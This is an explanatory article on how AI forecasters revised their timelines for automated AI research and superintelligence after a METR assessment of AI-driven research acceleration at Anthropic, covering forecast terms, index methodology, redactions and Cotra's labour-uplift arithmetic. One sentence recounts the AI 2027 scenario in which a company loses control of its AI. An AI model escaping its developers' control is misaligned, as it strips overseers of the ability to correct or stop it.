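# How forecasters revised their superintelligence timelines after METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic

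## Terms, actors and the forecasts before November 2026

On 5 November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures the capabilities and risks of AI systems, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reported that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI itself caused most of the speedup. Within two weeks, several well-known forecasters said that AI able to take over AI research, or even superintelligence, could arrive in 2027.

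Those forecasters had different events in mind and stated their odds in different ways, so their dates are hard to compare without some vocabulary.

### The milestones

Much of the debate borrows its terms from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI company. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also do the rest of the research job. It sets directions, picks experiments and learns from the results as well as the best human researcher, a skill the project calls research taste. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) count a company as having a SAR once it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

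A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best specialists in almost every kind of mental work, whereas a SAR could still be mediocre at law or medicine. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, again across virtually all cognitive tasks. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses the word for both a SAR and a TED-AI, so his date for "superintelligence" may refer to a less capable system than the AI Futures Project's date does.

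Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help. Mowshowitz points out that RSI has no single starting moment. A forecast of "RSI in 2027" can therefore mean anything from a noticeable feedback loop to a laboratory that can develop AI without human staff.

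The time from SAR to superintelligence depends largely on whether each doubling of the speed-up that AI gives to research comes faster than the last. Better research taste gets more out of every experiment, but good ideas become harder to find, and the company has limited computing power for testing them (its experiment compute). If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings take about 17 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, they take about 45. The 0.7 ratio comes from the AI Futures Project's forecasting work of April 2025, and 1.2 is the median case of its December 2025 model when improving taste is the only thing driving progress. The doublings sped up in 38% of that model's simulations. Eli Lifland, one of its builders, put the chance of getting from an Automated Coder to superintelligence at 30% within a year and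 60% within three years, so even a confident date for the Automated Coder would have left him very unsure when superintelligence would arrive.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Forecasters usually give either a median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, or a probability that it arrives by some date. The two can sound contradictory when they describe the same belief. Here is an invented forecast for a single milestone, as someone might have made it at the end of 2026:

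| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 40% |
| 2028 | 20% | 60% |
| 2029 | 10% | 70% |
| 2030–2039 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | |

The running total passes 50% halfway through 2028, so the median is mid-2028. The most likely single year (the mode) is 2027, though it has only a 40% chance. A journalist could fairly write that this person gives a 40% chance by the end of 2027, expects the milestone in 2028, or thinks 2027 is the most likely year. If the person later said "my median is 2028", a reader who remembered only the mode would wrongly think the forecast had moved later.

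Something similar happened in January 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland objected that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and other newspapers had compared the group's old most likely year with a new model's output. Several of them had also attributed that output to his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's own, slower settings.

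Real forecasts also have long tails. In December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085. His model's median was late 2030, but he chose a later one because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found. Forecasters call this kind of personal judgement an "all things considered" forecast.

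Many of the November 2026 forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", meaning that neither companies nor governments choose to hold development back. A forecaster who gives a milestone a 50% chance by the end of 2027 on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would push it past 2027, has an unconditional forecast of 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. The AI Futures Project settled on conditional forecasts only in August 2026, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they had not been clear about this before and that some of them had been assuming the opposite of what their supplementary notes implied. Comparisons between forecasts made before and after that date are therefore slightly imprecise.

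### METR, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project

Before November 2026, METR was best known for its time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. At a 50% success rate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours two years later. According to Anthropic, the time horizon's doubling time had shortened from about seven months to about four.

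Anthropic develops the Claude models and is one of the leading AI companies. Most of the evidence about its speed comes from Anthropic itself, because outsiders cannot see its unreleased models or how its staff work.

Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project. He worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI, and in 2021 he wrote a forecast of the years to 2026 that many readers later thought had held up well. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he broke with OpenAI in mid-2024 and founded the project to write a sequel to that forecast. Lifland, who joined him, ranked first on the forecasting leaderboard of the research organisation RAND.

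### AI 2027 and its authors' revisions

The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, supported by numerical forecasts. OpenBrain's AI fully automates coding early in 2027. It then takes over research, with each generation speeding up the development of the next, and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. In the story's two alternative endings, the company either races ahead and loses control of its AI or slows down.

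Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he and Lifland treat as equivalent to TED-AI, was 2027 when work on the first draft of *AI 2027* began in January 2024. By publication, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Both medians then moved later for most of a year. The last row below subtracts about a year and a half from the January figures, based on the shift reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

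| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI | Lifland's median for TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecasts moved later more because the modelling improved than because AI progress disappointed. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model put full coding automation about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The AI Futures Project attributed about one of those years to revised parameters, one to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and one to adding experiment compute as an input. The largest share, about two years, came from changes in how the model estimated AI's effect on research speed before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing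 returns to research effort, and a bug had inflated the early speed-ups. This effect had the weakest evidence of any quantity in the forecast because nobody had measured it well, and it was the quantity METR's report would later address most directly.

Events in early 2026 led forecasters to move their dates earlier again. New models kept to the faster time-horizon trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four. Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete at 80% reliability, from three years to one. His median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found that the world was moving at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario,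 a figure they later raised to about 75%.

### Mythos Preview: a trend or a single step?

Five days after the April update, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting security flaws. METR could say only that the model's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because that was near the limit of what its tests could measure. Attention turned to another metric, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from dozens of benchmarks. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI, partly from internal tests. On the AECI, Mythos Preview appeared to represent about six months' worth of progress in two months.

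Anthropic's own trend fits show how fragile that reading was and how little data it rested on. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 if it began one model later, with Opus 4.6.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd weighed four explanations that spring. First, the score might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up after lagging on the index. Second, Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute that it could not repeat. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times larger. Third, AI might be learning general skills for long tasks, in which case the faster pace would last. Fourth, AI might already have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that the feedback loop had begun. Todd thought the first two explanations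 were the most likely. He also cited an estimate that put Mythos Preview on Epoch's existing trend, but it only rescaled Anthropic's scores, so it was not a second measurement.

Todd used arithmetic to argue against the feedback loop. In an opt-in staff poll, Anthropic's researchers estimated that Mythos Preview made them work about 4x as fast, a measure called labour uplift. Todd doubted this because software developers in an earlier METR study had greatly overestimated their own gains. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the true figure at about 1.6x. Research also needs computing power, which AI assistance does not supply, so Todd estimated that a 1.6x labour uplift would raise the overall pace of progress only about 1.2x. If the pace grows as a fixed power of labour speed, those two numbers imply an exponent of about 0.4. Even a true 4x uplift would then raise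 the pace only about 1.7x, short of the 3x needed to make six months of progress in two.

That argument seems sound as an explanation of what produced Mythos Preview. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic also credited the gains it could identify to human research, though it kept the details private. But the argument has no bearing on how much Mythos Preview would speed up work on its successors. The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, provided little evidence on that question. It returned to the old trend line, but Anthropic announced it only nine days after Mythos Preview, too soon for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to it.

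The uplift figure therefore mattered a lot. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal 4x means that Anthropic would be equally happy with its present position or with no AI and staff who could do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings. The post considers this very unlikely and adds that good evidence for it would radically shorten the author's timelines. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey whose small sample and framing made it weak evidence. METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

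Anthropic's June essay reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's codebase. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. Human code review had also become a bottleneck. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, asked what the figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. Under every standard economic model he tried, coding agents alone would more than double a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagreed.

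People at OpenAI and Anthropic had been reporting since at least late 2025 that AI was starting to speed up their work. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that the speed-up was significant but less than a doubling of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this less firmly, giving a central estimate just under two and allowing that the true figure might be higher. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors.

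Outside forecasters had so far reacted mildly. The AI Futures Project's August update moved its dates only slightly earlier, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of its authors, put the chance of a SAR arriving before 2029 at 50%.

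## What METR found inside Anthropic

Until November, people outside Anthropic could judge its speed only from the company's publications and its released models' scores. METR saw far more, including results for unreleased models, but Anthropic kept much of it out of the published report.

### What METR had access to

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models, and used most of them for data analysis.

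METR called the access unprecedented. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered. The list includes metrics on pretraining (a model learning from huge amounts of text) and reinforcement learning (a model practising tasks and getting feedback on the results), the compute used for each, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could still turn down individual requests. As Brinsa notes, METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it knew them only from records and what employees said.

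Partway through METR's investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that point. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose any redactions and to say whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted information. It reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

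### How the AECI measures a change of pace

The main public number comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models take all of them, so a plain average of scores would mean little. Epoch AI's index instead gives each model one number for its ability and each benchmark one number for its difficulty, and assumes that they are related by an S-shaped curve:

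score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together. Anthropic's version applies the same idea to its own set of benchmarks.

Suppose a is 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and one more unit of ability raises the score to 73%. But a model three units above the difficulty scores 95%, and another unit adds only three percentage points. Once models have nearly mastered a benchmark, large differences in ability change the score only slightly, and the estimate of ability depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about the few hard questions that remain. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way.

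METR estimated the acceleration by dividing the rate at which AECI scores rose after October 2025 by the rate before then. It could date an unreleased model by the day when most Anthropic employees got access to it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, uses a recent trend of about 29 points a year. With a ratio of 1.9, the earlier trend would have been about 15 points a year.

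Points on the index have no natural meaning, but dprkay notes that a straight line on it corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, METR's older measure. If that holds, a slope twice as steep means the time horizon doubles in half the time.

METR published several figures that are easy to confuse:

| Figure | What it describes | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9x | AECI slope since October 2025, relative to the slope before | Main estimate |
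| 1.5x to 2.8x | The same AECI slope ratio | 95% confidence interval |
| 1.1x to 2.9x | The same AECI slope ratio | Range across other ways of doing the analysis |
| 1.4x | The AECI slope ratio when the data include all developers' models | One alternative estimate |
| About 2x | Anthropic's overall pace on well-specified tasks | Judgement, based partly on redacted evidence |
| 1.3x or 3x | Anthropic's overall pace on well-specified tasks | Values that would not have surprised METR |
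| About 80% | AI's share of the current acceleration | Guess |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about as much progress in the last year as it previously made in two. The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1x would mean hardly any acceleration. The benchmark data alone therefore suggest a substantial speed-up but do not establish one.

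METR suggested two explanations for the drop to 1.4x when it included other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the 1.4x misleading. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on Claude Mythos Preview, had raised the opposite worry about Anthropic's internal index, that the company might optimise more heavily for its own benchmarks and so score better on them than in Epoch AI's independent tests. The published evidence does not settle which is right, and the gap between 1.4x and 1.9x is large enough to affect extrapolations.

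### What the unreleased models add

Anthropic had already estimated an acceleration of about 1.7x in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for one of its Haiku models. Mowshowitz reports that the newer internal models raised the figure to about 1.9x. The change is small compared with the width of the interval. The unreleased models matter more as evidence about the shape of the trend.

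The unreleased models made a lasting change in the pace of progress look more plausible. From the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump, with few implications for the future, and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a jump alone.

They do not rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. dprkay redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fit the data quite well. With the change of slope delayed until ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, the new slope was 1.69 times the earlier one.

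An invented example shows why this matters to forecasters. If the old trend was 15 points a year, a slope 1.9 times as steep adds 28.5 points in a year. A one-off jump of 4 points followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep adds almost the same, so nobody could tell the two apart from the score after one year. In the second year, though, the first trend adds another 28.5 points and the second only about 24.5.

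dprkay still thinks that METR is right about the present. On this reading the pace was about 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently, so a single straight line since October 2025 would hide a pace that is still rising. That would be more worrying than a steady 1.9x, but the data are too sparse to show it. Two of the unreleased models also share dates with public ones and differ from them by less than two points, which dprkay takes to mean that they are versions of the same underlying model. If so, they add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

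### The wider judgement and its baseline

METR's main conclusion is broader than the AECI estimate. Most of the team judged that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement also drew on non-public evidence, so it could have come out well above or below 1.9x.

METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. It attached no probability to this range, so anyone who uses the range in a forecasting model has to decide how likely the true value is to fall outside it. Lifland and colleagues describe the range correctly, but Mowshowitz labels it a "CI" (confidence interval). The similar range of 1.5x to 2.8x does have a stated probability, but it applies only to the AECI slope.

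"Well-specified tasks" have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Benchmarks consist mostly of such tasks, whereas much of research also requires deciding which experiment is worth running next. METR said the link between its benchmark figures and broader real-world ability was uncertain.

Summaries of the report also compare the pace with different periods. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as "a year ago". Read literally, this compares the present with November 2025, when the faster trend had already begun. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares the year to October 2026 with the previous twelve months, which leaves out the first seven months of METR's nineteen-month baseline. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) gives the baseline as the previous year and a half, which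 is close to METR's.

These differences matter because a low baseline inflates the ratio. METR warned that Anthropic may have been relatively slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was. If Anthropic's normal pace was 15% faster than METR's baseline, for example, an acceleration of 1.9x would shrink to about 1.65x.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

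METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Linch's summary, that AI causes "almost all" of the acceleration, is stronger than what METR wrote.

The figure applies to October 2026, not to the whole of the previous year. METR thinks that other factors probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that AI is now the main reason the faster pace continues.

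To use the 80% in a forecast, one has to convert it into the speedup from AI alone. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would give a pace of 1.8x. If the causes multiply rather than add, it would give 2 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.74x. The choice of method makes little difference compared with the uncertainty about the overall pace. With the first method, an overall pace of 1.3x gives about 1.2x from AI alone, while 3x gives about 2.6x.

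METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which was its firmest public claim about causes. The claim is consistent with compute continuing to grow at a similar rate. It counts against one explanation for Mythos Preview that commentators had discussed in the spring, an unusually large training run that Anthropic could not repeat. dprkay still found it hard to see how Mythos Preview could be so much better than Opus 4.7 without a jump in compute, and suggested that Mythos Preview may have been on the compute trend while Opus 4.7 was below it.

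Ruling out compute leaves several other possible explanations. In a comment added to the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* after METR's report, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the scores of OpenAI's models on the ordinary ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because the agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster by about the same factor only in late 2025, and the change is visible in public data. nostalgebraist asks why the same improvement in training, reaching Anthropic later, could not explain its speed-up.

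This is a good objection to treating the change of slope as evidence of AI-driven research. It is a weaker objection to METR's position, since METR also thinks non-AI factors mattered a great deal in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since then, and METR's reasons for attributing it to AI are largely redacted.

Some of the interviews are public. One researcher, whom Brinsa cites, told METR that testing an idea used to take a day or two of programming, so some experiments never happened, but that with AI help people now tried far more ideas. AI could plausibly speed up research this way even if it contributed no ideas of its own. However, by dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, one as the biggest factor in the speed-up and the other as one of the two biggest. Another favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.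 Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees voted with emoji reactions on how much faster the most capable internal model made them at their own work. The average in October was about 12x, compared with about 4x in an opt-in poll about Mythos Preview in the spring. METR had already criticised a more careful staff survey in May, and it treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence.

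The polls also measure labour uplift rather than the pace of progress, so a 12x uplift and a 2x pace can both be true. Cotra argues that doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 12x. The rise from 4x to 12x is probably better evidence than either number alone, since some of the bias in self-reports may have stayed the same, but nobody can tell whether the same people answered both times.

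The other public evidence is the eightfold rise in merged code, which Anthropic and Kwa had interpreted differently. The public evidence as a whole makes a large contribution from AI likely, but it is not enough to tell whether AI's share is 80% or, say, 40%.

According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So far AI has mainly made human researchers faster. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may matter as much to forecasters as the 2x figure, because a bottleneck would be the most natural reason to expect the pace to level off. Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis.

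### What readers can and cannot check

METR's report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It also published no figures for the acceleration at individual stages of training, or for AI's share of it.

Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could help other AI developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is credible, since competitors could use a description of what makes research faster. But it would apply equally well to evidence that weakened METR's conclusions, so readers can't tell from it whether the redacted parts support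 those conclusions. METR said the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Outsiders can redraw the AECI graph and fit other trends to it, as dprkay did, or look for the same break in Epoch AI's public index, as nostalgebraist did. They can also look at METR's tests of publicly available models, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported two weeks later in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They cannot verify the scores of the unreleased models, the claim about training compute or the 80% figure.

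Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the AECI is only the part of the case it was allowed to make, and that the redacted evidence makes a stronger one. METR's description of that evidence as the most informative gives his reading some support. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Mowshowitz also notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes them less likely to have interpreted the ambiguous evidence to fit their existing beliefs, though readers still can't check that without seeing the data.

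### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company intends to manage the risks of increasingly capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, meeting the threshold requires two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be advancing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and the speedup must be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

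In the week of METR's report, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before offering shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report. Based on the public version, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

METR's findings more than meet the second condition, which requires only plausible attribution. The first condition is harder to judge. It requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI mattered much, whereas METR compared the present with an average over nineteen months that may have been slow for Anthropic. It also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's figure is for well-specified tasks. But the word "expect" means that Anthropic could meet the condition before the pace has doubled. Cotra's reading seems reasonable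 insofar as one accepts METR's baseline, and Anthropic's more cautious wording is also defensible. The estimate is so imprecise that it is hard to tell whether Anthropic has reached the 2x threshold.

The same difficulty had come up in August, when Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests were saturating. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought the central estimate in the private version was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied an acceleration of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

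METR published its criticisms on the same day as the main assessment, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. In May, METR had similarly accepted the February report's conclusion that the risk was very low but found its evidence inadequate to support that conclusion.

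## How Ajeya Cotra's calculation leads from a doubled pace to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra argued that doubling the pace at which one company improves its models might put superintelligence within reach. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment, Cotra calculated that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace of progress, it must be speeding up the company's researchers about tenfold. Cotra warned that a speed-up of that size could compound very rapidly.

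Cotra works at METR but saw only the public version of the report, so the calculation takes METR's main judgements as given. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research helped with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the post. The calculation is therefore weak independent support for the AI Futures Project's forecasts, which came out four days later and rely on a similar model of research.

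### Why algorithms must improve more than twice as fast

The calculation starts from effective compute, which combines the two sources of better models:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gains

Anthropic sometimes calls the algorithmic gains "compute multipliers", because a better algorithm achieves what would otherwise take more chips. AI assistance can help researchers find these multipliers, but it doesn't directly give the company more chips.

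If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude, effective compute grows tenfold a year. Doubling the pace fits two years of growth into one, so effective compute must grow a hundredfold a year, or two orders of magnitude. METR found that growth in training compute did not speed up. If training compute still supplies half an order of magnitude a year, algorithms must supply the other one and a half, which is three times their old rate.

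In general, the growth rate of algorithmic gains has to rise by this factor:

2 + (growth rate of training compute / growth rate of algorithmic gains)

The factor is 3 if algorithms and compute used to grow at the same rate, and 2.5 if algorithms grew twice as fast. Cotra considers 2.5x to 3x reasonable but continues with 2x to 3x, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

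### From algorithms to researchers

Finding better algorithms takes researchers to think of ideas and computing power to test them. Cotra combines the two with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. With equal weights it is:

algorithmic progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, quadrupling labour only doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. The required labour uplift is therefore the square of the algorithmic speed-up. A 2x speed-up requires a 4x uplift, 2.5x requires about 6x and 3x requires 9x, which is how Cotra arrives at a range of 4x to 9x. Linch makes the same point with the Manhattan Project, arguing that physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to an atomic bomb.

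Greenblatt's growth model, which Redwood Research published in April, has the same structure with slightly different numbers. It gives labour a weight of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45, and attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs:

overall pace = 2/3 × (labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45) + 1/3

Labour and experiment compute here are multiples of what they would have been without the acceleration. A 4x labour uplift makes algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace takes a labour uplift of about 5.3x.

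The weights are guesses, and the uplift needed to double the pace depends heavily on them. Greenblatt also finds labour weights of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would require uplifts of 3.7x and 21x respectively. In April, Anthropic wrote that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it then observed, or about 40x if one takes its staff poll literally. In Greenblatt's formula, that would mean a labour weight of about 0.25. He was very sceptical, and thought that a true 40x uplift would much more than double the pace.

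The formula also magnifies METR's uncertainty about the pace. The table below uses METR's central judgement and the two values that would not have surprised it. It assumes that AI causes 80% of any acceleration and that algorithms provide two thirds of progress, and it does not yet allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall pace | Pace from AI alone | Algorithmic speed-up required | Labour uplift with equal weights | Labour uplift with Greenblatt's weights |
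|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | about 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.8x | 1.7x |
| 2x | 1.8x | 2.2x | 4.8x | 4.2x |
| 3x | 2.6x | 3.4x | 11.6x | 9.2x |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 2.3 in pace but by more than 5 in the uplift required. In the bottom row, a company's researchers would have to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. The top row requires an uplift only slightly above the 1.6x that Greenblatt already credited to Mythos Preview in the spring.

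### Harder ideas, and the figure of ten

Cotra's last adjustment is for diminishing returns. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Before AI contributed much, hiring and growing compute offset this enough to keep the pace roughly steady. A faster pace uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the faster pace.

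An invented example shows the rough size of this effect. Suppose total research input has to grow 1.6-fold a year to sustain the old rate of algorithmic progress. At 2.5 times that rate, it has to grow by 1.6^2.5, or 3.2-fold. After four months, the company needs about 1.26 times as much research input as its old growth would have supplied. If the extra has to come from labour, which has a weight of one half, labour must rise by a factor of 1.26^2, or 1.6, which raises the initial requirement from 6.25x to 10x.

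Cotra's figure is also about 10x, but according to the post it is very uncertain and could plausibly be substantially higher or lower. It depends on how long the faster pace has lasted. In the example, a full year at that pace would raise the requirement to about 26x.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time-warp bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten assistants is not equivalent, because a researcher with ten assistants does not get ten times as much valuable work done. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

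### Whether researchers are really ten times faster

Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to the average of about 12x in Anthropic's October Slack polls, but the two numbers may measure different things. The calculation requires what Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration, the strict sense of uplift in which people do everything faster, even meetings. Employees may instead have estimated how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which can be a far higher number because people use AI for many tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

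Kwa's July estimate is based on the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic rather than on survey answers. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend about half their time coding and that AI has not sped up the other half. A Cobb-Douglas function then gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8x.

The estimated overall uplift depends little on how well code can substitute for other research work. If it substitutes poorly, agents would have to make coding about 23 times as fast for researchers to produce eight times the code. Researchers would then spend 17% of their time on coding, and the overall uplift would be 2.75x. If code substitutes very well, coding would need to be only about 4 times as fast, but researchers would spend 95% of their time on it, and the uplift would be 3.07x. The estimate falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x after accounting for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important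 code.

The quality of the code is a more serious problem. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking the middle of that range, Kwa reduces the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2x. Some of the new code may also have little value. But AI probably helps with more than coding, and a 1.3x speed-up in everything else would raise the basic estimate to 3.2x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x.

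Kwa's estimate is well short of 10x, but it is for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's poll average roughly tripled between the spring and October. If the true uplift also tripled, it would have reached about 7.5x, and Kwa's estimate would not contradict Cotra's. This reasoning holds only if the rise in the polls reflects a real change in uplift.

### How the acceleration could compound

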